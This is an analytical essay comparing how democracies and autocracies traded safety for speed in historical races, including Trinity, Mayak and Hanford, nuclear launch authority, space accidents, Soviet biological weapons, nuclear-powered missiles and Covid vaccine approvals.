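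In 1946 Teller and two colleagues set out the argument in a secret report. They chose the most dangerous value for any number they were unsure of, and still found that hot air would radiate energy away faster than fusion could supply it. The margin was smallest at extreme temperatures, but to heat enough air to those temperatures, a bomb would have to burn about 1,500 tonnes of nuclear material. Trinity's core weighed about six kilograms. Even so, they called for more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

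Compton later told the novelist Pearl Buck what risk he had been willing to take, and writers have since given three different figures. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* says the project was to continue only if the chance of ignition was below three in a million. In Scientific American's version, Compton approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million. The historian James Hershberg, in Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*, says three in ten million. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, these odds correspond to about 6,900, 770 and 690 expected deaths, respectively.

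Taken at face value, Compton's limit of a three-in-a-million chance of disaster shows that he feared disaster intensely. It implies an effective enmity of 0.000003, compared with 0.5 for the democracies in the earlier examples. If Compton thought that stopping meant certain defeat, he rated the end of the world more than 300,000 times as bad as a German victory. If he thought that stopping would raise the chance of defeat by only ten percentage points, he rated it about 33,000 times as bad. Trinity is therefore poor evidence that the United States was careless about global disasters, because its scientists considered the risk they took with the whole world almost non-existent.

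That confidence may not have been justified. Ord compares their work with the calculations for the Castle Bravo test of March 1954, on which physicists at the same laboratory had spent much longer. The physicists expected an explosion of 5 megatons and got one three times as large, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not react. The fallout reached inhabited islands in the Pacific and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. If there was a 1% chance of a comparable mistake in the work on the atmosphere, and such a mistake would have left a one in a thousand chance of ignition, the overall risk would have been one in 100,000. That is more than three times Compton's limit, even if the calculated odds were far smaller.

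Ord also criticises how the physicists checked their work. Wartime secrecy kept outsiders from reviewing it, and the people checking it wanted their country to have the bomb. He suggests that a second team could have studied the problem independently, or that a few people could have had the job of arguing against a test. Either would have occupied a handful of physicists for a short time. Secrecy was a far greater obstacle to these precautions than haste, and this is the clearest way in which the race made the global danger worse.

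Hitler heard about a similar danger. Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg would not say for certain that a chain reaction could be kept under control. In the passage that Ord quotes, Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of turning the earth into a star, but he also joked about it. Speer wrote this after the war, when he had a reputation to repair. No known record shows that American physicists told Roosevelt or Truman about the risk to the atmosphere. If they never did, no elected official weighed that risk, and voters could not have punished anyone for taking it.

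### How far Germany had got

At first the Americans had good reason to fear a German bomb. German chemists had discovered fission in December 1938, and by the following April the German war office had a secret nuclear project. In June 1942 Compton warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. He had no intelligence from Germany and assumed that its physicists knew what he knew.

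The Germans knew much of this, but according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, they had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. They never built the factories it would have needed. The Americans did build them, and by Ord's figures their spending on the bomb rose from about $15 million in the first three years to $1.8 billion in the next three.

The United States therefore responded to Germany mostly by spending more money, which in the race model raises capability without changing safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that safety suffered too, because progress came to seem more certain. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 they could forecast the remaining work quite accurately, which suggests a more decisive race. However, the article's only evidence that the United States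 then gave safety less weight is the decision to go ahead with the Trinity test despite Teller's fears. That decision is very weak evidence if the calculations had already satisfied Teller, as Ord believes.

Timing is a bigger problem for any explanation based on Germany. British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, agreed that a German bomb was unlikely but would not rule one out. In November 1944, eight months before the Trinity test, an American team searching captured laboratories found documents in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the team's chief scientist, recalls in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* that they proved Germany had no atomic weapons.

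In the model, a state with no competitor has no reason to cut safety. But once Germany was out of the race, work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, did not slow down, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, the United States was still at war with Japan, which had no prospect of a bomb. Truman's advisers also wanted him to know whether the bomb worked by the time he met Stalin at the Potsdam conference, which opened the day after the test. Fear of Nazi Germany can explain why the project began and grew so quickly, but the decision to test in July 1945 must have had other causes. Albert Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to act in 1939, later said that he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

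### Chicago and New Mexico

The project also endangered Americans in more ordinary ways. In late 1942 a labour dispute delayed work on the planned site for the first nuclear reactor, in a forest outside Chicago. Compton let Fermi build the reactor under the stands of a sports ground in the middle of the city instead, without asking the president of the university. The reactor had no radiation shield. If the control rods failed, three men above it were to pour a cadmium solution over it by hand. Fermi ran it on 2 December at very low power, and nothing went wrong. Compton gave up the safer forest site to save time, while he still believed that Germany might be ahead.

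The more likely danger at Trinity was fallout. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2024), a research organisation in Washington, include a warning from two Los Alamos scientists that radioactive dust might force nearby towns to evacuate. Groves agreed to radiation monitors and an evacuation plan, largely to avoid lawsuits, but he cared more about secrecy. If soldiers had to evacuate people, the army would blame gas shells in an exploding ammunition dump. Six days before the test, Oppenheimer approved evacuation for anyone facing a total dose of 60 to 100 roentgen, at least 600 times the daily limit of 0.1.

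The army evacuated nobody. Fallout contaminated more than 1,100 square miles, and the planners had overlooked young girls at a camp and a family living near a canyon where radiation was high. Researchers at the National Cancer Institute later attributed to the fallout 9.7% of thyroid cancers and 0.3% of all cancers among people living in New Mexico in 1945. Congress did not include the state's residents in its compensation scheme for fallout victims until 2025. Horowitz and colleagues expect governments to be wasteful with lives when they do not pay for the harm, and in this case the government did not pay for 80 years.

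The race against Germany gives little support to the model's account of regime type. Autocratic Germany took fewer risks than the democratic United States because it hardly raced. The United States did lower its safety, accepting a danger to the atmosphere that everyone shared and dangers in Chicago and New Mexico that it alone bore. But it did so out of enmity, because it feared what Hitler would do with a bomb. It was not reacting to a careless competitor, since the Americans had no idea how careful German scientists were. Emery-Xu and colleagues are probably right that the United States would have taken fewer risks if its rival had been Britain.

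### Mayak and Hanford

After 1945 the autocracy, the Soviet Union, was behind and had strong reason to hurry. According to Houghton, American forecasters thought 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Its plutonium came from Mayak, the plant where a waste tank exploded in 1957. The American equivalent was Hanford, in Washington State, which had made the plutonium for the Trinity test. The two plants did the same work with similar methods and produced the same kinds of waste, so they can be compared more closely than most other parts of the nuclear rivalry.

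| | Mayak | Hanford |
|---|---|---|
| First reactor started | June 1948 | September 1944 |
| Average recorded dose per worker over a career | About 800 millisieverts | Under 30 millisieverts |
| Main early release | About 2.75 million curies into the Techa river, 1949–1956 | About 740,000 curies of iodine-131 into the air, mostly 1944–1947 |
| People moved because of it | About 7,500 | None |
| First detailed public account | Around 1990 | 1986 |

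A person who receives 1,000 millisieverts of radiation in a short time is likely to become ill. In 1951, the worst year at Mayak's chemical plant, the average worker received more than 1,100 millisieverts, about 40 times what the average Hanford worker received in an entire career. Doctors diagnosed chronic radiation sickness in about 1,500 Mayak workers. Mayak's official daily limit was about 0.1 roentgen, much the same as the American one, but managers let workers exceed it when production required it.

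A repair at Mayak in January 1949 shows how the Soviet bomb programme traded safety for speed. The tubes that held the uranium in the plant's only reactor were corroding, and the operators had to shut it down. They could have discarded the fuel while replacing the tubes, but the Soviet Union did not have enough uranium for a second load. So workers pulled out about 39,000 pieces of radioactive fuel, inspected them and put the good ones back. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, joined in and received a large dose of radiation. The repair took weeks, while finding new uranium would have taken many months.

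The plant also harmed people downstream by pouring liquid waste into the Techa, a small river from which villagers drank. Most of the radioactivity went in during 1950 and 1951. Hanford put its most dangerous liquid waste in tanks, some of which later leaked, but it was much less careful about what it released into the air. The two totals in the table are hard to compare because iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, while the strontium and caesium in the Techa have half-lives of about 30 years.

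Hanford could reduce its releases of radioactive iodine by waiting, because the iodine decayed quickly. Letting used fuel cool for 32 days before dissolving it cut the release to a sixteenth of what it would have been without a wait, and after 90 days almost no iodine was left. During the war, operators were in too much of a hurry to wait that long. More than nine tenths of Hanford's iodine releases had occurred by the end of 1947, before the Soviet plant at Mayak had a working reactor. Releases then fell as Hanford lengthened the cooling time and installed filters, even though the Soviet Union was catching up.

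One exception came in December 1949, three months after news of the Soviet test, when Hanford deliberately dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days and let about 8,000 curies of iodine drift over the surrounding towns. The air force wanted to practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants from a distance. It told none of the residents, who learned of the release in 1986. A democracy had exposed its own citizens to radiation because of its rival, though it did so to gather intelligence rather than to make plutonium faster.

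The autocracy clearly accepted more danger here, and there is little sign that the democracy lowered its own safety in response. This fits the model, in which a democracy reacts less to a careless rival when disasters are private, as nearly all of these were.

Regime type was not the only cause of the Soviet bomb program's poor safety. At least three other causes contributed. The Soviet Union was much poorer than the United States, and the war had destroyed a large part of its industry. It was also behind in the race, and it was short of uranium. Ord describes uranium as easy for most of the powers to acquire but a serious constraint for the Soviet Union. With more of it, Kurchatov could have thrown the fuel away. Radiation doses at the chemical plant began to fall after 1951, while Stalin was still alive, and by the 1960s they were a small fraction of their earlier level. The country was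 still an autocracy, but it had its bomb, more uranium and better equipment.

Even so, a poor democracy in a hurry would have found it harder to treat people this way. Mayak's workers could not leave without permission, the Techa villagers had no newspaper to complain to, and prisoners built much of the site. American voters knew nothing about the iodine from Hanford. The plant's good record with its workers may owe as much to DuPont, the chemical company that built it, as to voters. DuPont had made explosives for over a century and had learned to prevent accidents.

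### Who could order a nuclear attack

A government wants its nuclear weapons to work whenever it orders their use, and never otherwise. Measures that help with the first aim tend to harm the second. If only the president can give the order, an enemy may prevent any reply by killing him or cutting his telephone lines. Letting commanders in the field act alone reduces that risk, but one of them may then start a nuclear war by mistake.

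President Eisenhower accepted more of the second risk. As *Safety Not Guaranteed* recounts, he gave American commanders in Europe advance permission to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, mainly in case they could not reach him. He knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" might then start a war. He kept the permission secret, so it could not deter the Soviet Union, and its purpose must have been to help American forces fight better if war came. The commanders had detailed instructions by the end of 1959, which President Kennedy left in place.

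Suppose that each person with this authority has a one in a thousand chance per year of using it by mistake. Over ten years, the chance of a mistake is about 1% with one such person and about 9.5% with ten who act independently. These figures are illustrative, but spreading authority multiplies the danger whatever the true numbers are.

The Soviet Union kept tighter control over its nuclear weapons. In the 1950s a separate organisation guarded most of the warheads, away from the aircraft and missiles that would carry them, and officers in the field had no standing permission like Eisenhower's. But the system had gaps. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Soviet troops on the island had short-range nuclear weapons, and little except orders from Moscow, sent twice, stopped them from firing. On 27 October, as American ships dropped small charges around a Soviet submarine, its captain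 reportedly considered using his nuclear torpedo until a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him down, though crew members' accounts of that day differ.

On this issue the democracy accepted more danger than the autocracy, and the danger was almost entirely shared. The democracy probably did so partly because it was behind in conventional forces. The Soviet army in Europe was larger, and Western commanders expected to have to stop it within days.

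Regime type may also have mattered, but in the opposite direction from the one assumed in the model. Soviet rulers, like other autocrats who fear a coup, had reason to keep nuclear weapons out of their generals' hands. Central control served mainly to protect the party, but it also made accidents less likely. An American president had no such fear and could trust his generals. The disaster value does not capture this effect, because a ruler can be careful with a technology for reasons unrelated to how bad an accident would be.

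Tight control was also dangerous, because a government that can lose all power to retaliate in one strike on its capital has a reason to launch early in a crisis. By the mid-1980s the Soviet Union had built Perimeter, a partly automatic system to pass on the order to retaliate if its leaders were dead. In the United States, Kennedy had locks put on American weapons in Europe from 1962, which reduced the risk that Eisenhower had taken.

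### From Sputnik to the first crews

The space race was slower and more public, and a failed launch would rarely hurt anyone outside the country that attempted it. Eisenhower was in no hurry to launch a satellite until Sputnik went up on 4 October 1957. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat his change of mind as an example of a race to the bottom between two close and visible competitors. The United States brought the delayed Vanguard project forward, and in December its rocket rose about a metre, fell back and exploded on live television. In January 1958 an army team launched the first American satellite on a different rocket, which had already flown several times.

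Vanguard is weak evidence for a race to the bottom. Hurrying led to the loss of a rocket and embarrassed the United States, but nobody died. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that the space race was probably less dangerous than many others. The United States again responded mainly by spending money, and from 1964 to 1966 NASA received more than 4% of the federal budget.

The Soviet Union took more serious risks, several of them for show. In October 1964, some months before NASA was due to fly two astronauts together, it launched Voskhod 1 with three cosmonauts. To fit them into a version of a cabin designed for one person, the engineers left out the spacesuits and the ejection seat, so the crew had no way to escape if the rocket failed early in the flight. They came back safely. The third man served no military purpose, but Khrushchev's political bias was high because a first in space was worth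 a great deal to him and he bore almost none of the danger.

### Nedelin, Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

The worst accident of the period happened on 24 October 1960 at the Baikonur launch site, where engineers were preparing the first flight of a new intercontinental missile, the R-16. The missile had developed faults after they fuelled it. Safe practice was to drain the tanks before repairs, but that would have meant weeks of delay, and Soviet leaders wanted a success before the anniversary of the revolution on 7 November. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the missile forces, had the repairs done with the fuel on board and sat on a chair near the rocket to watch. An electrical fault started the second-stage engine, which burned through the full tanks below it.

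| Accident | Deaths | Main findings | Main changes | Time until next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-16 missile, October 1960 | Between about 75 and 125 | Faulty control system; far too many people near a fuelled rocket | Corrected wiring; fewer people at the pad | Three months |
| Apollo 1, January 1967 | 3 | Fire in pure oxygen, probably electrical; flammable materials; a hatch the crew could not open in time | Quick-opening hatch; air mixture at launch; new wiring and materials | 20 months |
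| Soyuz 1, April 1967 | 1 | Main parachute stuck in its container; reserve tangled | Larger, smoother container; more uncrewed flights | 18 months |

Leonid Brezhnev, later the Soviet ruler, led the inquiry into the R-16 and punished nobody, reportedly because the survivors had suffered enough. Newspapers said that Nedelin had died in an air crash, and the truth did not appear in print in the Soviet Union until 1989.

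This disaster is weak evidence that autocracies are more reckless than democracies. The R-16 was a weapon, so it is better compared with American missiles than with the American space programme, and the United States had a comparable missile accident. On 9 August 1965, a fire in the underground silo of a Titan II missile in Arkansas killed 53 workers. The air force had left the fully fuelled missile in place while contractors welded and painted around it. Removing it first would have been safer but slower. The air force took this risk even though the United States already had far more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union.

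The two accidents of 1967 are even more alike. On 27 January, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown inside their Apollo spacecraft when a fire broke out. NASA had not classed the rehearsal as dangerous, because the rocket had no fuel in it. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly more than normal air pressure, in which many ordinary materials burn fiercely. NASA had used pure oxygen since its first crewed flights, to save weight and keep the equipment simple, so the choice did not come from a late rush to the moon. Haste did contribute to the spacecraft's poor wiring. More than a year before the fire, the manager of the Apollo programme had complained in writing about the contractor's shoddy work and missed deadlines.

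On 23 April, just before the May Day holiday, the Soviet Union launched Vladimir Komarov in the first crewed Soyuz and planned to send a second spacecraft to join him in orbit. Soyuz had made two uncrewed flights, both with serious faults, and a third rocket had burned on the launch pad. One of Komarov's solar panels failed to open, his controllers cancelled the second launch, and he died the next day when his parachutes failed. The second spacecraft had the same parachute fault, so its three cosmonauts would probably have died as well if it had flown.

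The Soviet decision was the worse of the two, because managers flew a man in a spacecraft that had never completed a flight without problems. Both sides then grounded their crews for about a year and a half and fixed more than the part that had failed, even though each believed the other might reach the moon first. An autocracy that did not mind disasters would have flown again much sooner.

The two governments differed in what they told the public. NASA's review board published a long and damaging report within ten weeks, and Congress questioned officials in open hearings. The Soviet government announced Komarov's death the same day, since it had already announced the flight, but gave only a brief explanation. It also kept secret for 25 years the death of Valentin Bondarenko, a trainee cosmonaut who died of burns in March 1961 after a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber. News of his death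 might have led NASA to reconsider using pure oxygen in its cabins, though American test chambers had also caught fire before 1967 and NASA had continued to use it.

### Testing on the ground

The largest difference in care between the two moon programmes was in engine testing. NASA fired the first stage of every Saturn V moon rocket on a test stand before its flight. The first stage of the Soviet N1 had 30 engines, and the Soviet Union never built a stand to fire them together because it would have taken too long and cost too much. Soviet engineers tested a sample from each batch of engines and learned how the whole stage behaved by launching it. All four N1 launches between 1969 and 1972 failed, and one destroyed its launch pad. None of the 13 Saturn V launches ended in an explosion.

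Less money and a later start explain most of the gap here. The Soviet government did not commit to a moon landing until 1964, three years after Kennedy had, and it split a smaller budget between rival design bureaus. No crew flew on an N1, so its managers risked hardware rather than lives. A democracy with the same budget and delay might have skipped the same tests.

The United States took one large gamble on a crewed flight, accepting more risk than it had planned, partly because the Soviet Union was close behind. In August 1968 NASA began planning to send Apollo 8 around the moon that December, on only the third flight of the Saturn V. On the second flight, in April, the rocket had shaken violently and lost two engines. The landing craft was late, so going without it kept the programme moving, but officials had also seen intelligence that the Soviet Union might soon send cosmonauts around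 the moon. NASA traced and fixed the faults from April before the launch, and the flight succeeded.

On the whole, the autocracy took more risks with its crews, while the democracy lowered its safety slightly on a few occasions. Nearly all of the danger was private. Being behind does not explain every Soviet risk, because the Soviet Union was ahead in crewed flight when it launched Voskhod 1, though it had fallen behind by the time it launched Soyuz 1. Neither country was fighting for its survival, so that does not explain the risks either. The remaining explanations are wealth and the rulers' wish for victories by a certain date. Wealth does not explain Voskhod 1, since no shortage of money forced anyone to put a third man on board. Kennedy also wanted a victory by a certain date, but his deadline was the end of the decade, while the Soviet deadlines were often the next public holiday.

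## Biological weapons, nuclear-powered missiles and vaccines

In the race model, a democracy usually cuts its own safety when it faces a careless autocracy. Three rivalries seem to contradict this. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union then greatly expanded its own programme. The United States cancelled a nuclear-powered cruise missile in 1964, and Russia later developed one, with several people dying in the process. In 2020 Russia and China began using Covid-19 vaccines before large trials had shown whether they worked, while American and European developers waited for results. These cases count against the model unless the democracies were not racing or had reasons to be careful that the model leaves out.

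### Why the United States gave up biological weapons

By 1969 the United States had been developing biological weapons for about 25 years and had not always been careful. Three workers at Fort Detrick, the programme's main laboratory in Maryland, died of infections they caught there. In September 1950 the navy secretly sprayed San Francisco with bacteria it believed were harmless, to see how far a cloud of germs would travel.

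According to *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the US programme, the weapons had only just become usable when President Nixon gave them up on 25 November 1969. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) records his orders that the United States not use biological weapons of any kind, whether they killed people or only made them ill, and that it limit its research to defence. In February 1970 Nixon extended the policy to toxins, poisons that living things produce. The government destroyed its whole stockpile over the next three years.

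Nixon told the public that biological weapons might cause global epidemics and harm future generations. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention a similar argument, that such weapons are quite likely to infect the side that uses them. If these fears drove Nixon's decision, the case supports the idea that democracies care more than autocracies about avoiding disasters.

But Nixon treated chemical weapons very differently. In March 1968 nerve gas from an army test in Utah had killed thousands of sheep and caused a public outcry. Nixon nevertheless kept chemical weapons for retaliation in the 1969 memorandum and asked only for better safety measures. If he had mainly feared accidents, he would more likely have given up chemical weapons, which had just caused one. He might have feared germs more because an epidemic could be far worse than a gas leak, although most of the germs in the American arsenal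 did not spread easily from person to person.

The weapons' low military value is a better explanation. A National Security Council staff summary concluded that germs meant only to make people ill had "no basic deterrent function" and no apparent use in retaliation. They might help a country that struck first against an unprepared enemy that could not hit back harder. The United States already had nuclear weapons for deterrence, and Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that he would answer a germ attack with a nuclear one. Germ weapons were also cheap enough for poor countries to copy, so a country with a large nuclear arsenal would be better off if nobody had them. The National Security Archive points out that neither Nixon nor Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, mentions the decision in his memoirs, which suggests that they did not think they had given up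 much.

Nixon might also have stopped because he did not know what the Soviet Union was doing, although American officials certainly knew something about the subject. The CIA's *Secretariat Summary of USIB Agenda for 13 February* (1969) lists a new joint estimate of Soviet chemical and biological capabilities, to replace those of 1963 and 1964. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* notes that the director of the CIA prepared a briefing on the same subject for the National Security Council's meeting a week before the announcement. Neither source includes what the agency told officials. The council's memorandum also ordered the agency to keep monitoring other countries' ability to wage biological warfare.

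American officials were therefore following the Soviet programme, though they probably did not know how much offensive work it involved, and its great expansion had not happened yet. Ignorance better explains why the United States did not restart its own programme in the 1970s than why it still did not do so in the 1980s, when the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* openly accused the Soviet Union of keeping an offensive programme in breach of its treaty obligations.

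### The Soviet programme after 1972

The treaty was the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, which claimed to make medicines and vaccines but secretly developed weapons. Kanatjan Alibekov, its deputy head until he left for the United States in 1992, later said it had employed about 30,000 people.

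According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Soviet biologists said that they had put performance ahead of safety partly because the United States might catch up. The United States had left the race by then, but many Soviet officials did not believe Nixon's announcement and assumed that the American work had continued in secret. In the model, a state that leaves the race makes its rival safer only if the rival notices. The Soviet Union could not verify the American withdrawal, so it behaved as if the United States were still competing.

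Nixon's order also gave a suspicious reader some grounds for doubt, because it allowed research into "offensive aspects" of biological agents where defence required it. From outside, a laboratory growing a dangerous germ to test a vaccine looks much like one growing it to make a weapon.

### Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Emery-Xu and colleagues wrongly give the date as April 1982 and the death toll as more than 100. The best study, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994), lists 66 people who died and 11 who survived. The Russian government's list for compensating families had 68 names. The researchers removed three because re-examined tissue samples did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man.

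Local medical officials told the researchers that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records. The researchers instead interviewed relatives and neighbours, read gravestones and pathologists' notes, and mapped where 66 of the patients had been in the first week of April. Sixty of them lived or worked in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Sheep and cattle died in six villages further along that line, up to 50 km away. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes inside the strip. The classes began on 2 April, and the first patients fell ill on 4 April. Between those dates, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April.

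Meselson and colleagues estimate that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores escaped. They could not establish what the laboratory had been doing or why the spores got out. Alibekov told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. He also said that hundreds of thousands of people could have died if the wind had blown towards the city. That seems far too high, because between 1% and 2% of the workers at a ceramics factory in the path of the spores became ill, and 2% of the city's 1.2 million people would be 24,000.

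Secrecy added to the harm. The army did not tell even the local health authorities what they were dealing with, and Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* argues that doctors could have saved more lives if they had known. Laboratory tests identified anthrax on 11 April, nine days after the leak, and by the end of that day at least 21 people had died.

The civilian response was then quite thorough. Medical teams took antibiotics to patients' homes, fire brigades washed buildings, and clinics vaccinated about 80% of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. But the authorities blamed contaminated meat. They put up posters warning people about it and burned meat at roadblocks, which did not address the real cause. Soviet doctors repeated the meat explanation in the United States in 1988 and reported 96 cases and 64 deaths.

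American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at the laboratory from early on, but they could not prove it. Documents from the National Security Archive show that Matthew Meselson had doubts at first, partly because most of the evidence came second-hand from Soviet doctors. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk that April had also noticed nothing unusual. In 1992 a newspaper quoted Boris Yeltsin as saying that the KGB had admitted military work was the cause. Yeltsin was by then Russia's president, and in 1979 he had been the Communist Party's chief in the region.

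Anthrax does not pass from person to person, so the danger at Sverdlovsk was private. In the model, a democracy has less reason to cut its own safety over private dangers. Other Soviet work carried a shared danger. In 1971 an outbreak of smallpox in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea, killed three people before the authorities contained it. A former Soviet general later blamed a weapons test on a nearby island, although other officials denied it. Biopreparat kept developing smallpox as a weapon after the disease had disappeared from nature and most countries had stopped vaccinating against it, so a leak could have started an epidemic anywhere.

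Defensive research is dangerous too, even in a democracy. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate of about one accidental infection for every 100 years of full-time work in American high-security laboratories, so a programme with 500 such workers should expect about five a year. In autumn 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, killing five people in the worst biological attack in American history. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at Fort Detrick, an army laboratory that Nixon had restricted to defensive work, although a panel of the National Academy of Sciences later found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

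### Project Pluto

A nuclear-powered cruise missile heats air in a small reactor and blows it out of the back, so it can fly for hours or days without running out of fuel. Shielding thick enough to protect people nearby would make the missile too heavy to fly. The missile therefore exposes everyone underneath it to some radiation, and a crash scatters the reactor's contents on the ground.

The United States began work on such a missile in 1957 under the name Project Pluto. It was meant to fly just above the ground at three times the speed of sound and drop hydrogen bombs on Soviet targets. On 20 May 1964, engineers in the Nevada desert successfully ran a full-sized reactor for it at about 500 megawatts for five minutes. The government cancelled the project on 1 July, after spending about $260 million on it.

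Safety was part of the reason. No one could find a good place for a test flight, because a missile that went off course might carry a radioactive reactor over a city. Engineers considered tying the missile to a long cable in Nevada, or flying it over the Pacific and sinking it in deep water afterwards. In a war, it would also have passed over American allies on its way to the Soviet Union.

By 1964 the United States had better weapons. A ballistic missile cost less than Pluto, was almost impossible to shoot down and could reach the Soviet Union in half an hour, while Pluto would have taken hours. Officials also worried that Pluto was provocative and might lead the Soviet Union to build a similar missile.

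The United States was not especially careful about reactors at the time. In January 1965, half a year after cancelling Pluto, it deliberately blew up a nuclear rocket reactor at the same test site to study the effects of an accident. It kept developing nuclear rockets for space travel until 1973. If it had opposed flying reactors on principle, it would have stopped this work too.

### Burevestnik

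President Putin announced Russia's version, Burevestnik, on 1 March 2018. He presented it as an answer to American missile defences, which the United States had been free to expand since it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. A missile with almost unlimited range could fly around radars and interceptors. Later that year, American intelligence officials told reporters that Russia had tested it four times between November 2017 and February 2018. They said it had crashed every time and that the longest flight had lasted just over two minutes.

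On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a naval test site near the village of Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company. Some reports say two soldiers also died. In Severodvinsk, a city about 30 km away, radiation briefly rose to between 4 and 16 times its normal level, according to Russia's weather service. The defence ministry said at first that a liquid-fuelled engine had exploded and that radiation was normal. The city government reported the rise and then deleted its statement. Rosatom acknowledged within two days that the test had involved a radioactive power source. American officials said the explosion happened while Russia was recovering a Burevestnik from the sea. Russia has not confirmed this.

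Some of the injured went to a civilian hospital in Arkhangelsk, where staff treated them without knowing they were contaminated. The army had similarly withheld information from doctors at Sverdlovsk 40 years earlier. This time the secret lasted a few days, because residents had their own radiation meters and access to the internet.

Russia continued developing its Burevestnik missile. In October 2025 its chief of staff, Valery Gerasimov, told Putin that one had flown 14,000 km in about 15 hours on nuclear power. Norwegian intelligence confirmed a test at Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic, and Norway's radiation authority measured nothing unusual. Putin told his commanders to start preparing to deploy the missile.

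Russia accepted a danger with Burevestnik that the United States had refused half a century earlier. The two countries were never racing to build such a missile, so the case cannot show how a democracy reacts to a careless competitor. Attitudes to radiation also changed greatly between the American programme of 1964 and the Russian one of 2019, so the different decisions may reflect the period rather than the regime.

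The missile was also worth more to Russia than to the United States. The United States did not need a missile that could fly around Russian defences, because Russia had no nationwide missile shield. Russia feared that American defences would one day stop most of its ballistic missiles, and a careful democracy in its position might have wanted something similar. But Russia already had far more warheads than the existing American defences could stop, and many Western experts think that Burevestnik adds very little. If they are right, the remaining reason for accepting the danger is prestige, which benefits the ruler more than the engineers who faced that danger at Nyonoksa.

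### Vaccines before the results

Developers normally test a vaccine in three phases. In the first two, they give it to tens or hundreds of people to see whether it produces an immune response and has common side effects. In the third, they give the vaccine to thousands of people and a placebo (an inactive injection) to thousands of others, and compare how many in each group fall ill. In 2020, Russia and China allowed some people to receive vaccines before phase 3 had produced results.

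| Vaccine | First permission for use outside trials | Evidence at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CanSino (China) | 25 June 2020, for the armed forces | Early trials, about 600 people |
| Sinopharm and Sinovac (China) | 22 July, for emergency use | Early trials only |
| Sputnik V (Russia) | 11 August | Early trials, 76 people |
| Pfizer–BioNTech (United States and Germany) | 2 December in Britain, 11 December in the United States | Phase 3, about 43,500 people |
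| Moderna (United States) | 18 December in the United States | Phase 3, about 30,400 people |

Of the 76 people in the Sputnik V trials, only 40 received both doses. A trial that small can miss dangerous side effects. If none of n people suffers a particular side effect, statisticians can usually rule out only rates above about 3/n. That is about one in 13 for 40 people, and about one in 7,000 for the roughly 21,700 who received the vaccine in Pfizer's trial. Even a trial as large as Pfizer's can miss rarer side effects, such as the blood clots that affected very roughly one person in 50,000 to 100,000 after the AstraZeneca vaccine. Doctors discovered those clots only after millions of people had had the injection.

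China had a practical reason to start vaccinating early. It had so few infections at home that it had to run its phase 3 trials in other countries, where getting results took longer. But the low infection rate also meant that most people vaccinated early had little to gain. The first recipients included soldiers, employees of state companies and people about to travel abroad. By November, Sinopharm said that nearly a million people had received its vaccines.

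The democracies were under pressure to hurry too. President Trump said repeatedly that a vaccine might be ready before the election of 3 November. On 8 September the heads of nine American and European companies, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, promised to ask regulators for permission only after phase 3 trials had shown that a vaccine was safe and effective. On 6 October the American regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), published a further requirement that at least half of the participants be observed for at least two months after their last dose, because most serious side effects appear within that time. Trump had said two weeks earlier that the White House might reject such a rule and that it looked political.

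Pfizer and BioNTech announced their first result on 9 November and applied to the FDA on 20 November, once they had two months of safety data. The rule therefore delayed their application by at most 11 days after they knew the vaccine worked. It also made approval before the election practically impossible.

### Where the speed came from

American and European developers produced vaccines in less than a year, when development had usually taken many years, and they still completed phase 3. They saved most of that time by spending money. A company normally waits for trial results before it builds a production line, because the line is useless if the vaccine fails. If the trial and the construction each take four months, the company has doses after eight. If it pays for both at once, it has doses after four, but if the vaccine has an even chance of failing, a $1 billion production line carries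 an expected loss of $500 million. The American government took on many of these losses through Operation Warp Speed, which committed more than $10 billion to vaccines. In July, for example, the government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the vaccine proved successful.

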